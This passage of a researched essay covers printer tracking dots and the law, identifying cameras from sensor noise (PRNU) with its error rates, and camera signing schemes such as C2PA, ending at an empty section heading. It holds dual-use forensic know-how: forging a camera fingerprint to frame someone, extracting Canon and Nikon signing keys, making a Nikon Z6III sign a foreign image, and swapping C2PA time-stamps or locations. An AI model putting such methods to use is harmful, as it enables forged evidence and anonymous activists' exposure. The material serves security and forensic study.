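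Retailers could link a serial number to an address without knowing that the dots existed. In Pinsent Masons' *Secret tracking codes in laser printers cracked*, a spokesperson for the British online shop dabs.com said the company had never heard of the dots. But it recorded serial numbers to track products through its warehouse, and could use one to find the delivery address if required.

### The legal arguments in the United States

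In Tuohey's article, John Morris, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked for a law limiting the use of the marks and, at a minimum, a notice to buyers. In *Printers and Privacy*, Ramasastry (2005), a law professor at the University of Washington, argued that the First Amendment protects much of what people print, and that the Supreme Court has recognised a right to speak anonymously in some situations, such as political pamphleteering. People who know that their printer identifies them may decide not to print a protest sign or a membership list.

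She also pointed out that the government appeared to ask companies for customer records without a subpoena. No law stopped it from passing the information to a foreign government, which might want to identify a student who had criticised it from the United States. Private litigants might also try to use the dots to authenticate a document or establish when somebody printed it. She called on Congress to prohibit uses that threatened privacy or free speech.

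A lawsuit would be difficult because the First Amendment restrains the government, while private companies print the dots. Ramasastry argued that companies become agents of the state when they cooperate with law enforcement. The strength of that argument depends on who started the marking and under what pressure, and Xerox gave two accounts. Its spokesman Bill McKee told Musgrove that the company was assisting an agency that had asked for help. Crean had said that Xerox built the first system in-house because foreign governments might otherwise have kept its machines out. McKee's account would help someone suing the US government much more than Crean's. The argument is easier to make when an agency asks a company for a customer's name, because the government is then clearly acting.

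EFF seems to have requested records to fill this gap. In a letter dated 27 July 2005, it asked the Secret Service for contracts with manufacturers and records of any inducements the government had offered them. It also asked for cases in which agencies had used the marks on letters, pamphlets or posters, and for memoranda on why the public should not know. On its web page *Is Your Printer Spying On You?*, EFF described gathering information as a necessary step before any legal challenge or new legislation. No court seems to have tested the argument in these years.

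### Did every manufacturer agree?

In a 2015 note on its *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots*, EFF wrote that some of the letters and minutes it obtained in 2008 suggested a secret agreement between governments and all major manufacturers of colour laser printers. Such an agreement would be broader than the arrangement with the Japanese manufacturers' association, but EFF said it still did not know whether one existed.

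By 2008, EFF had found dots from 111 printers by 13 companies, according to Infopackets' *Your Printer May Be Spying On You*, which is consistent with a wide agreement. McKee said that year that in many cases a company could not do business internationally without the technology. That would give every exporter a reason to adopt it, even without a signed agreement.

A brand could also sell marked printers without having decided to mark them. EDRi reported that a handful of companies, including Canon, Toshiba and Ricoh, made the print engines used in many brands' machines. This may explain why EFF saw dots on pages from several Lexmark models, although Lexmark reportedly joined the manufacturers' association only in 2008, according to O'Huiginn's *Tracking dots in printers*.

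EFF saw no dots on pages from any of the 14 Oki models or four Samsung models on its list. Either these companies did not take part, or they marked their pages in a way EFF could not see. The tests cannot show which, so the claim that every manufacturer took part is plausible but unproven.

EFF decoded only the DocuColor code in this period. The fact-checking site Snopes later credited it with also cracking the codes of Canon, Hewlett-Packard, Epson and Brother, but EFF had only found dots on pages from those brands' printers. Snopes also quotes a 2008 statement by Lorelei Pagano, the Secret Service's counterfeiting specialist, that no other US body could decode the information. Anyone had been able to decode DocuColor pages with EFF's program for three years by then, though her statement may still have been true of other brands. It did not cover the foreign police forces that had the BITMAP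 software.

### The question to the European Commission

In November 2007 Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission about the legality of the tracking codes. Franco Frattini, the commissioner for justice, replied on 23 January 2008 that the Commission knew of no specific national or European law on tracking mechanisms in colour laser printers and photocopiers (*Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, 2008). He wrote that the information on a page did not necessarily include personal data, but that to the extent it allowed somebody to identify individuals, processing it "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights". He added that the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive would apply whatever technology was involved.

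Privacy campaigners welcomed the answer, but its conclusion was conditional. The Register's *Secret printer ID codes may breach EU privacy laws* (2008) explained that Frattini did not find a breach because Hassi's question included no evidence that anyone was using the dots to identify individuals. O'Brien thought a ban on the printers was unlikely, and hoped at most that the answer would give European officials some leverage.

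Such evidence was available inside the EU, where Europol was already handling BITMAP requests from national police forces. Frattini did not mention this in his answer and may not have known about it.

Frattini's doubt that the dots were personal data makes sense for a serial number by itself, particularly if the printer belongs to a copy shop or a large office, but much less for a home printer when the seller can look up the buyer. By his own reasoning, the legal position depended as much on the records kept about the printer as on the dots.

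### Printers without visible dots

The disclosures do not appear to have led to any law on printer marking in the United States or the European Union. According to a summary quoted in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (2014), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, no law required companies to track printer users or prevented them from stopping or offering an opt-out. Some manufacturers had acknowledged the marks in their documentation, but none had explained exactly how they worked. Only some companies, therefore, had met Morris's minimum demand of a notice to consumers, and they had met it only in part.

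Owners of a colour laser printer could look for yellow dots by shining a blue light on a printed page. EFF's list of models let people check before they bought a printer, but EFF had always cautioned that a "no" on the list meant only that it had seen no yellow dots. In 2017 it warned that all recent commercial colour laser printers probably printed some kind of tracking code, including those it had listed as free of dots, and it stopped updating the list.

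In June 2017, EFF said that some of the government documents described a later generation of tracking technology, which apparently shifts dots the printer would print anyway instead of adding new ones. A blue light would not reveal such a code, because every dot on the page would belong to the picture or the text. To find it, an investigator would have to know where each dot should have been and measure how far it had moved.

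## Identifying a camera from its sensor noise, 2006 to 2026

Some pixels on a camera's sensor respond slightly more strongly to light than others, and these differences stay the same from one picture to the next. The resulting pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU) or the camera's fingerprint, links a photograph to the camera that took it. Like a printer code that shifts existing dots, the pattern consists of tiny deviations, but no manufacturer put it there. The tutorial *Digital image forensics* describes it as an unintentional watermark.

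An investigator would normally check the file's metadata first. Phones and cameras typically store the make, model and time with each picture. Some cameras add their serial number, and a phone may add its location. In December 2012 the magazine Vice published a photograph of John McAfee, the antivirus entrepreneur, who was hiding from the Belizean police. The file contained coordinates in Guatemala. McAfee first said he had faked them, then confirmed he was there, and Guatemalan police arrested him within days.

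Anyone can delete a picture's metadata, and can rewrite it undetected unless the camera has signed the file. Many websites also remove metadata when a user uploads a picture. The sensor pattern is in the pixels, so it can remain after the metadata is gone.

### From reference photographs to a match

The first researchers to identify individual cameras by sensor noise used the signal that pixels produce in darkness. *Forensic Camera Identification* (Martin, Maxion and Newman, 2024) explains that this method did not work on pictures taken in ordinary light. In 2005 and 2006, Jan Lukas, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan of Binghamton University in New York published one that worked on such pictures. *Digital Cameras Have Unique Fingerprints* (Schneier, 2006) quotes an article reporting that Fridrich's laboratory had linked 2,700 pictures, without error, to the nine cameras that took them.

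The method treats the recorded brightness I of each pixel as a sum of three parts:

I = I₀ + I₀K + Θ

Here I₀ is the brightness that a flawless sensor would record, K is the pixel's own small error, and Θ is all other noise. Because K multiplies the brightness, a pixel that is 1% too sensitive adds 2 units to a brightness of 200 but only half a unit to a brightness of 50. The set of K values for all the pixels is the fingerprint.

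To estimate it, the examiner collects photographs known to come from the suspected camera. Martin and colleagues used 30 for each camera. A denoising filter F makes a smoothed copy of each photograph, and the examiner subtracts this copy from the original:

W = I − F(I)

The residual W keeps the fine noise and loses most of the scene. In any single residual, random noise swamps the sensor's pattern. But the random noise changes with every picture and the pattern does not, so combining many residuals brings the pattern out. In 2006 Lukas, Fridrich and Goljan simply averaged them. A later formula, which became standard, gives more weight to bright pictures, where the pattern is stronger. For each pixel, over n photographs:

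K = (W₁I₁ + W₂I₂ + … + WₙIₙ) ÷ (I₁² + I₂² + … + Iₙ²)

Suppose a pixel's true error is 0.01. In a bright picture its brightness is 200 and its residual is 2.3, while in a dark picture the figures are 50 and 0.1. The formula gives (2.3 × 200 + 0.1 × 50) ÷ (200² + 50²), or about 0.011, which is close to the truth. Averaging the two relative errors, 0.0115 and 0.002, would give about 0.007, because the dark picture would count as much as the bright one. (The numbers are for illustration.)

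Cameras of the same model also share some patterns, which come from how they process and compress pictures. *Camera Fingerprint*, the page where the Binghamton University group distributes its code, describes two cleaning steps. The first removes a "linear pattern" that runs along rows and columns, and the second suppresses regular repetitions such as those left by JPEG compression. According to the page, skipping the second step increases error rates.

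The examiner then extracts a residual W from the questioned picture in the same way, and multiplies the fingerprint by that picture's brightness. The product, IK, is the pattern that the suspected camera should have left in this particular scene. The examiner measures the correlation ρ between W and IK, then slides one over the other and measures it again at every possible shift. If the camera took the picture, one alignment should produce a sharp peak. The peak-to-correlation energy (PCE) measures how far the peak stands out:

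PCE = ρ(peak)² ÷ average of ρ² at shifts away from the peak

Dividing by the average gives some protection against hidden repeating patterns, which raise the correlation at many shifts and so lower the ratio. The usual threshold for attributing the picture to the camera is a ratio of 60, at which the peak is nearly eight times the typical size of the correlation elsewhere.

The examiner needs a candidate camera for this comparison, but the police need not have seized it. The reference photographs can be pictures that somebody has posted under their own name, provided the website has not altered them too heavily.

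### A million photographs from Flickr

A test on nine cameras could not show how often two cameras in a large population would match by chance. Goljan, Fridrich and Tomáš Filler could not buy thousands of cameras, so they used pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Their *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (2009) covered 6,896 cameras of 150 models and, according to Martin and colleagues, 1,053,580 images.

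At a threshold of 60, the method recognised the true camera for 97.62% of the pictures and rejected 99.9976% of the wrong pairings, or all but about one in 42,000. *Forensic Camera Classification* (Khanna, Mikkilineni and Delp, 2009) also reported accuracy close to 100% in a laboratory test. The Flickr results became the basis of the method's reputation, and many later researchers kept the threshold of 60.

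Flickr users tend to upload their better pictures, so the collection contained few that were much too dark or too bright. Martin and colleagues wanted to know how well camera identification worked on the badly exposed pictures that often turn up in investigations. The 2009 images are no longer available, so the researchers used 8,400 pictures from 28 smartphones, with an app that varied the exposure of each scene.

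For normally exposed pictures, the method found every true match and had a false positive rate of 0.08%, or one in 1,250, which is more than thirty times the 2009 rate. For dark pictures, the false positive rate rose to 0.54%, or roughly one in 200, which Martin and colleagues consider typically unacceptable in forensic work. For bright pictures, the method missed about one true match in six. An expert who quotes the 2009 rate for an underexposed phone photograph may therefore make the evidence sound much stronger than it is.

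### Police tools and evidence in court

The researchers worked closely with investigators from early on, and one aim of Fridrich's project was to deliver the code to the US Air Force and the FBI. *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (Iuliani, Fontani and Piva, 2020) names two products that police forces use: PRNU Compare Professional, developed by the Netherlands Forensic Institute, and Amped Authenticate, sold by the Italian company Amped Software. According to the paper, investigators often apply the method to serious crimes such as child sexual exploitation. In those cases it can link a picture found online to a camera found in a suspect's home, even if the file has lost its metadata.

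US federal judges decide whether to admit scientific evidence using criteria from the Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. One criterion is the method's known or potential error rate, so the 2009 figures mattered to lawyers as well as researchers. Martin and colleagues call the procedure tested in 2009 "court-approved". Iuliani and colleagues cite *United States v. Railey*, a 2011 case in the federal court for southern Alabama, as an example of its use in evidence. They give only the citation in a footnote and don't describe how the judge weighed the error rate.

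An expert could reasonably have given a judge the 2009 figures in 2011, when no comparably large test existed. But an average over 150 models is a poor guide to the risk for one model. Ideally, a judge would know how often the method confuses two cameras like the defendant's on pictures like the one in evidence. Martin and colleagues propose that prosecution and defence experts use separate error rates for particular kinds of image, and offer their exposure tests as a template.

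### Suppressing or copying a fingerprint

Someone who wants to prevent a match can try to remove the pattern. Researchers have mostly studied doing this by estimating the fingerprint and subtracting it, or by disturbing the alignment between the picture and the sensor. Subtracting the right amount is difficult, because too little leaves some of the pattern and too much leaves an inverted copy. Ordinary software can also weaken the pattern by accident. For example, video stabilisation shifts the pixels, and an examiner who does not correct for this will miss true matches.

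Copying a fingerprint is more dangerous for other people. In his 2006 post, Schneier asked whether someone could analyse 100 images from a camera and then doctor another picture to look as though that camera had taken it, and guessed that this would be relatively easy. Four years later, Goljan, Fridrich and Chen confirmed in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* that such a forgery could fool the detector. In their example, Eve tries to frame Alice by estimating the fingerprint of Alice's camera from photographs Alice has posted online, then adding it to an incriminating picture from a different camera. Eve also has to choose a plausible strength for the pattern and avoid compression traces that do not fit Alice's camera.

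Their defence for Alice, the triangle test, relies on imperfections in Eve's fingerprint. Eve makes the fingerprint by averaging photographs, so if she used 20, roughly a twentieth of each one's random noise remains in it. She copies this leftover noise into the forged picture along with the fingerprint.

Alice first makes a clean fingerprint from new photographs that Eve cannot have used. She then measures how strongly one of her old photographs and the questioned picture each correlate with this fingerprint. These two correlations predict how strongly the two pictures should correlate with each other if they share only the sensor's pattern. If both correlations are 0.1, the prediction is about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, before corrections for the pictures' content and the fingerprint's quality. A measured correlation of 0.03 would suggest that the questioned picture also contains the old photograph's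 random noise, which could happen only if Eve had used that photograph.

Goljan and colleagues tried this on six forged pictures, with settings chosen to favour Eve. When Eve had used 20 photographs, the test identified all 20 for every forgery, at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. When Eve had used 100, each photograph contributed less noise, and the test identified between 20% and 76% of them, depending on the forgery. They expect the test to be unreliable on single photographs if Eve has more than about 200.

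Alice can recover some of this loss by combining results. In one example with 100 stolen photographs, the test recognised 48% of them individually. Pooling the results for 40 of Alice's photographs, about half of them stolen, revealed the forgery about 99% of the time. Alice can also compare two forged pictures with each other, because both contain the same remnants. With 100 stolen photographs, this comparison detected 40% to 85% of the forgeries.

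For this defence, Alice needs her camera and, if there is only one forged picture, at least some of the originals Eve used. If Eve borrowed the camera, took new pictures and erased them, Alice would have nothing to compare. The test also requires an expert and many innocent photographs for calibration, though Goljan and colleagues think far fewer than the 669 they used may be enough. People now often post hundreds of photographs, which makes Eve's work easier than it was in 2010.

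Even so, Alice is better off than the victim of a forger who copies printer dots, because a copied grid can be identical to a genuine one.

### Linking accounts without a camera

Examiners can also compare pictures with each other when they have no suspected camera. Iuliani and colleagues list two such uses, deciding whether the same camera took two images and sorting a large collection by camera. *Large-Scale Image Clustering Based on Camera Fingerprints* (Lin and Li, 2017) presents a method for sorting very large collections of suspicious images. Investigators could use it to discover that hundreds of abuse images from different websites came from one phone.

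The same comparison could expose the person behind an anonymous account. Suppose an activist uses one phone to post protest photographs anonymously and family photographs under a real name. If both sets retain the sensor's pattern, anyone who collects them can test whether they came from the same phone. The family photographs are already linked to a name, so identifying the activist this way doesn't require a company's cooperation or a court's approval.

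An investigator with no particular camera to test could search a database of fingerprints. Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2010), in *Managing a large database of camera fingerprints*, developed fast ways to check whether a database contains a given fingerprint or that of the camera that took a given image. Geradts and Van Houten (2010), of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, presented *Identification of Cameras With Photo Response Non-Uniformity (PRNU) in Large Databases* to forensic scientists. At the 2009 false positive rate, comparing one photograph with a million cameras would produce about 24 false matches. Having many pictures from an account helps, because together they give a clearer fingerprint than one does. Shortening the stored fingerprints speeds up the search but makes errors more likely.

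A fingerprint database would also hold information about the photographs used to make the fingerprints. *On the Information Leakage of Camera Fingerprint Estimates* (2020) shows that this information is substantial, and proposes measuring the leak by how well someone can tell whether a given photograph was used. The traces of these photographs that help Alice expose a forgery could therefore reveal which private pictures the police used as references.

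### Phones that share a pattern

The Flickr test relied on the assumption that the patterns left after cleaning were unique to each camera. Kirchner (2022) writes only that manufacturing imperfections "are believed to make every sensor physically unique". Even if every sensor is unique, a camera's software can add its own pattern. Modern phones merge several exposures, sharpen faces and blur backgrounds before they save a picture, and two phones that run the same software may add the same pattern.

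Iuliani and colleagues tested this on more than 33,000 Flickr images from 45 recent smartphone models and 25 camera models. They compared the fingerprint of each person's device with pictures that other people had taken on the same model, where shared patterns do the most harm. Samsung, Huawei, Canon, Nikon, Fujifilm, Sigma and Leica devices were all strongly affected. The worst case that Martin and colleagues quote from this data is the Fujifilm X-T30, for which the method correctly rejected only 0.8% of pictures from other cameras of the same model. The sample contained only five of these cameras, but an error rate of 99% is far too high to attribute to chance.

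Iuliani and colleagues concluded that the method was no longer reliable on modern devices. They could not trace the problem to particular models, firmware or image content, and called on other researchers to help explain it. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the finding, since Fontani, a co-author, worked for Amped Software, whose own product uses the method.

Jan Butora and Patrick Bas found that Adobe's software adds its own pattern when it develops raw images, and that this pattern causes many of the false matches for conventional cameras. Iuliani and colleagues had excluded files whose metadata named any of more than 90 editing programs, but evidently this missed some edited pictures.

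*Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025) traces some false matches between iPhones to portrait mode, which keeps a person sharp and blurs the background. Blurring removes the background's natural noise, leaving it unnaturally smooth, so Apple's software adds synthetic noise. This noise comes from a fixed base pattern that depends on the iPhone model and software version. Two different iPhones can therefore add the same pattern, which correlates more strongly than the sensor's own.

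Apple added this noise to make pictures look natural, but it can serve as a class characteristic. In a controlled test, Vázquez-Padín and colleagues detected it in all but one of 402 portrait pictures, with no false alarms among 9,677 others. After locating the noise, they could exclude those parts of the picture and compare the rest. They tested this on three iPhone 11 Pro users whose pictures had produced false matches in the earlier data. With the threshold raised from 60 to 160, the only remaining error was a missed match. This is a good fix for a known pattern, but the test covered only three users, and examiners need a suitable base pattern for each combination of phone and software.

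Samsung's shared patterns are harder to avoid because they appear in the default photo mode. In *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025) found that the versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+ sold outside the United States share a diagonal pattern of unclear origin. Most comparisons between these phones scored above 60, whether or not the phone had taken the photo. For the cheaper A53 to A56 models, most scores exceeded 10,000, again in both cases.

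On the S10, an examiner can avoid the pattern by taking reference pictures in a "PRO" mode that saves raw sensor data. With a fingerprint made this way, the method produced no false matches at a threshold of 60 and recognised 94% of the phone's own pictures. But the examiner needs the phone itself, since pictures from the owner's social media account contain the shared pattern. The cheaper models do not save raw files. Shared patterns also make account linking less reliable, because two people with the same model of phone could appear to be one person.

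### Subtracting what identical phones share

Describing Apple's and Samsung's patterns took separate investigations, and a software update can change the patterns. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tried a correction that does not require knowing the shared pattern. They collected 40 pictures from each of 30 recent phones and sorted the phones by model and software version into eight groups. They used half of each phone's pictures to make its fingerprint and the other half for testing.

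Their method first calculates an ordinary score, a signed version of the PCE, for the questioned picture against every phone in the group. It then subtracts from the candidate's score the average score of the other phones:

Adjusted score = candidate's score − average score of the other phones in its group

A pattern common to the whole group raises every score, so the subtraction removes much of its effect. The remaining score should mostly reflect the candidate's own sensor. The table shows each method's true positive rate, meaning the share of pictures it linked to the right phone, at a threshold that allowed 5% false positives.

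| Phone and software | Phones in group | Ordinary score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 4 | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 6 | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, first version | 5 | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, second version | 3 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, third version | 2 | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.2 | 4 | 13.8% | 90.0% |
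| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.1 | 4 | 11.2% | 93.8% |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max, iOS 26.0.1 | 2 | 32.5% | 77.5% |

The ordinary score needed thresholds between 213 and 2,652 to keep false positives to 5%, so the traditional threshold of 60 is far too low for these phones. The improvement on the iPhones is strong evidence that each sensor still leaves its own pattern, which the shared pattern had hidden. The gains were smaller for the Pixel and Samsung phones, and the adjusted method still missed more than half of the true matches in one group.

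A false positive rate of 5% is about 2,000 times the rate in the 2009 test and far too high for a criminal case. Loison and colleagues chose it because they had too few phones to measure lower rates, with at most six in any group and as few as 40 wrong pairings to test. They also set each threshold on the same comparisons they used to measure success, but they recommend that examiners calibrate it on separate phones.

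A more basic problem is that the method assumes the phone that took the picture is among the candidates. Suppose there are four candidates of the iOS 26.1 kind, for which the adjusted threshold was 59. Phone A took the picture and scores 960, while B, C and D score 870, 800 and 790 (these scores are invented). A phone's adjusted score is its own score minus the average of the others. For A that is 960 − 820 = 140, which is a match. For B it is 870 − 850 = 20, so B's owner is cleared.

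Now suppose the police never find phone A and test a fifth phone, E, in its place. E scores 810. The phones other than B now average 800, so B's adjusted score rises to 70 and the method wrongly identifies B as the source, although its owner is innocent. B's adjusted score rose only because the comparison phones changed. The questioned picture and B's fingerprint are the same as before.

Loison and colleagues accept that the method is not ready for real cases, which usually require a yes or no answer about a single phone. They suggest trying a fixed set of comparison phones known not to be the suspect's, and testing whether the correction also works for night, portrait and zoomed pictures. To choose the right comparison phones, an examiner would also have to know which model and software version produced the questioned picture. The examiner would probably look for this in the metadata, but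 a forger can rewrite it.

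## Cameras that sign their photographs, 2010 to 2026

Some cameras sign each file as they save it, so that a forger can no longer rewrite the metadata undetected.

### How a camera signs a file

The camera computes a hash of the image and its metadata. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The camera then transforms the hash with its private key and saves the result in the file as the signature. A verifier uses the public key to reverse the transformation and compares the result with a new hash of the file.

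RSA, a common signing method, uses powers and remainders. In a simple example, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the picture's hash is 4. The camera raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the verifier raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash.

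If someone edits the picture and its hash becomes 5, the check fails. The editor would need a new signature, and making one requires the secret 7. (With numbers this small, anybody could work out the 7. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.)

The verifier must also confirm whose public key it is using. It does this with a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to, say, a Nikon camera. The verifier keeps a list of authorities it trusts, checks the authority's signature on the certificate, and then checks the camera's signature on the picture.

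A successful signature check proves that a particular key signed the image file's bytes, but not that the scene was real. If a photographer points a signing camera at a screen showing an AI image, the resulting photograph will pass the check, because the camera did take it.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* combines a C2PA signature with a check that the subject was three-dimensional, which helps detect photographs of a flat display. The depth check cannot detect a staged scene. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that individual photographers can now use the service to share proof of capture.

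Even the narrower proof holds only if nobody has copied the key out of the camera and the camera signs only what its own sensor captured. Both conditions have failed in Canon and Nikon cameras.

### Keys taken out of Canon and Nikon cameras

Canon offered picture verification on its mid-range and expensive cameras in the 2000s. IPA, a Japanese government agency that certifies the security of IT products, lists a certification report from October 2007 for the version on the EOS-1D Mark III. According to Computerworld, the Associated Press used Canon's system, which could also verify photographs used as evidence.

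On 30 November 2010 the Moscow password-recovery company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the signing key from a Canon camera. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) explained that the key could put a valid signature on any digital image. To demonstrate this, the company's analyst Dmitry Sklyarov and his colleagues signed pictures of astronauts planting a Soviet flag on the moon and of the Statue of Liberty holding a sickle. In a second release, ElcomSoft (2010) pointed out that Canon's own verification kit would accept such forgeries.

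Canon had used a keyed hash (HMAC), in which the same secret both creates and checks the code. Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) reported Sklyarov's explanation that the camera held this secret in readable form in its working memory. Anyone who could read that memory could copy the secret and sign pictures on an ordinary computer.

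Nikon's system used a private and a public key, so the checking software did not need the private key, but the camera still did. *Nikon Image Authentication System* (Katalov, 2011) announced on 28 April 2011 that ElcomSoft had extracted Nikon's signing key too. The mathematics of the signature was sound, and ElcomSoft blamed the way the camera handled the key.

Sklyarov said that Canon's flaw could not be fixed, and ElcomSoft complained in April 2011 that Canon had done nothing about it in half a year. A repair would be difficult because a camera with no protected place to store its old key has nowhere to protect a new one sent in a software update. The person trying to extract the key may be the camera's owner, who can work on it at home for months.

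Issuing a new key would not restore trust in older pictures, because a forger who has the old key can write any date into a file before signing it. A forgery made in 2011 can look exactly like a genuine photograph from 2009. ElcomSoft therefore said its discovery called into question all photographic evidence signed by Canon cameras, including pictures taken long before anyone had extracted a key.

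In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, Schneier (2011) recalled co-writing a paper on this problem fifteen years earlier. That paper proposed a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before. Someone who later steals the key cannot insert a new picture into the middle of the sequence without changing every link after it, and anyone who kept a copy of a later link would notice. But a chain would also show which pictures came from the same camera and in what order, which a photographer may not want to reveal.

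### What a C2PA record contains

Canon and Nikon had each built their own system and checking software. C2PA, which published its first specification in December 2021, gives all manufacturers a common format.

C2PA calls each statement about a picture an assertion. One assertion may give the camera's make and lens, another may list edits, and another may hold the hash that binds the record to the image. The camera lists its assertions in a claim and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, which is normally stored in the picture file.

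Suppose a picture editor at a newspaper crops a signed photograph. The editing program records the crop in a second manifest, includes the camera's manifest as an "ingredient", and signs the result with its own key. A reader can then trace the history from the newspaper's version back to the camera's.

The editor may also want to hide where the photographer stood, to protect her. C2PA lets the program remove the assertion that contains the location, but the new claim must record that an assertion of that type is missing. The program may not remove the list of edits or the hash that binds the record to the image, because without them nobody could judge the file's history or integrity.

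Any organisation that meets a published policy can run a certificate authority for the system (C2PA, 2025). C2PA then adds it to a trust list that checking programs, called validators, can use. A second list covers time-stamp authorities, which sign a statement that a signature existed at a given time. Certificates expire, but a time-stamp lets a validator accept an old picture if its certificate was still valid when the camera signed it.

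These lists are recent. Until the end of 2025, C2PA's verification website also accepted certificates on an interim list, which C2PA planned to freeze on 1 January 2026.

The issuer of a certificate can also revoke it early, for instance if somebody steals the key. Revocation should offer a way to deal with a compromised camera that nobody can repair, since validators everywhere can stop trusting its signatures. Nikon had to try revocation within a month of launching its C2PA service.

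### An AI picture signed by a Nikon Z6III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera with a software update on 27 August 2025. Photographers who registered for the Nikon Authenticity Service could load a certificate into the camera through Nikon's online service, Imaging Cloud. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had made the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

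Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had enabled signing on only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!", then moved the memory card to the signing camera. He selected that camera's multiple-exposure mode, which can overlay a new shot on a picture already on the card, and took the new shot with the lens cap on, so it added only a black frame. The camera signed the combined picture, and the online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes C2PA, accepted it.

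The camera's software had treated a file from a memory card as if it had come from the sensor. Horshack, unlike ElcomSoft, had not extracted a key or broken any cryptography. As a simple fix, PetaPixel suggested that the camera either refuse unsigned pictures in multiple exposures or stop signing multiple exposures.

The first forgery was a photograph of a graphic. Horshack then wrote a program that converts an ordinary image file into Nikon's raw format, and used it to feed the camera an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed result had an odd purple tint because his colour conversion was crude, which he attributed to lack of time. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* quotes him as saying that the program could encode any image data he gave it.

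Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and had suspended the service by the next day, when *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (Nikon Rumors, 2025) appeared. Later that month, Nikon told registered customers by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, and that the signatures on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

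This was unfair to customers who had used the camera honestly, but Nikon had little choice. The flaw had existed since the service began, so there was no date before which all signatures could be trusted. A genuine picture and a forged one could carry equally valid signatures from the same camera.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that, after the suspension, a camera lost its certificate only when it next synchronised with Nikon Imaging Cloud. A photographer who did not synchronise could therefore go on signing new pictures, including false ones. Horshack still thought that Nikon had done everything it could, and hoped that an update would soon allow the company to issue new certificates.

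Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted on 25 August 2026 that the service was still disabled a year later, and there is no sign that Nikon has resumed it since.

### Cancelled certificates that still pass

Revoking the certificates had less effect than Nikon's customers might have expected. Horshack found that the available validators did not check for revocation by default, although his forged pictures failed when he made one do so. He asked the developers of one open-source tool to turn the check on by default.

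The problem persisted into 2026. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, submitted Horshack's AI picture to two validators that C2PA lists as conforming to its standard. Adobe's reported the signature as valid and the other, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. (The study dates the revocation to November 2025, but Horshack's tests suggest that at least his own certificate was already revoked in September.)

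To protect privacy, C2PA made it optional for validators to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The standard allows only one way to check, in which the validator asks the issuer about the particular certificate. The issuer can then see that someone at a certain internet address is looking at a picture signed with that certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that it would be much more private for the validator to download a list of all revoked certificates and search it locally, because the issuer would not learn which picture anyone was viewing. C2PA forbids this method, so it seems to have given up security without getting the better privacy option.

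Another weakness is that an attacker can swap one time-stamp for another, because the time-stamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers to the time-stamp. Golaszewski and colleagues did this, and validators displayed the altered date without a warning. That matters in a dispute about whether someone took a picture before or after an event.

The standard also permits an "exclusion range", a part of the file that the signature does not cover. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone puts a photograph's location in this range so that the phone's owner can delete it later without invalidating the signature. The researchers changed the location in a signed Pixel photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. A viewer who sees a valid signature could easily assume that it also protects the location. By contrast, C2PA's rules for removing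 an assertion leave a record of the removal.

Authentic records can also fail verification. A signed picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature that lasts a year is of limited use for these records.

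The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* presents C2PA's Conformance Program as a way to verify that products create, sign and read these records correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification relied largely on what companies reported about their own products, and that nobody examined the source code. An outside laboratory evaluated Canon's system in 2007, but ElcomSoft extracted the system's key three years later. Certification based largely on self-reporting deserves less confidence than that outside evaluation did.

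The study concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That advice seems right when the signature is the only reason to believe a picture. A news agency that knows its photographer and receives the file directly is in a better position, because the signature adds to evidence it already has. Most of the faults look repairable. Golaszewski and colleagues write that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, published in January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, though version 2.4 in April addressed none of the remaining concerns.

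### One certificate for each photograph

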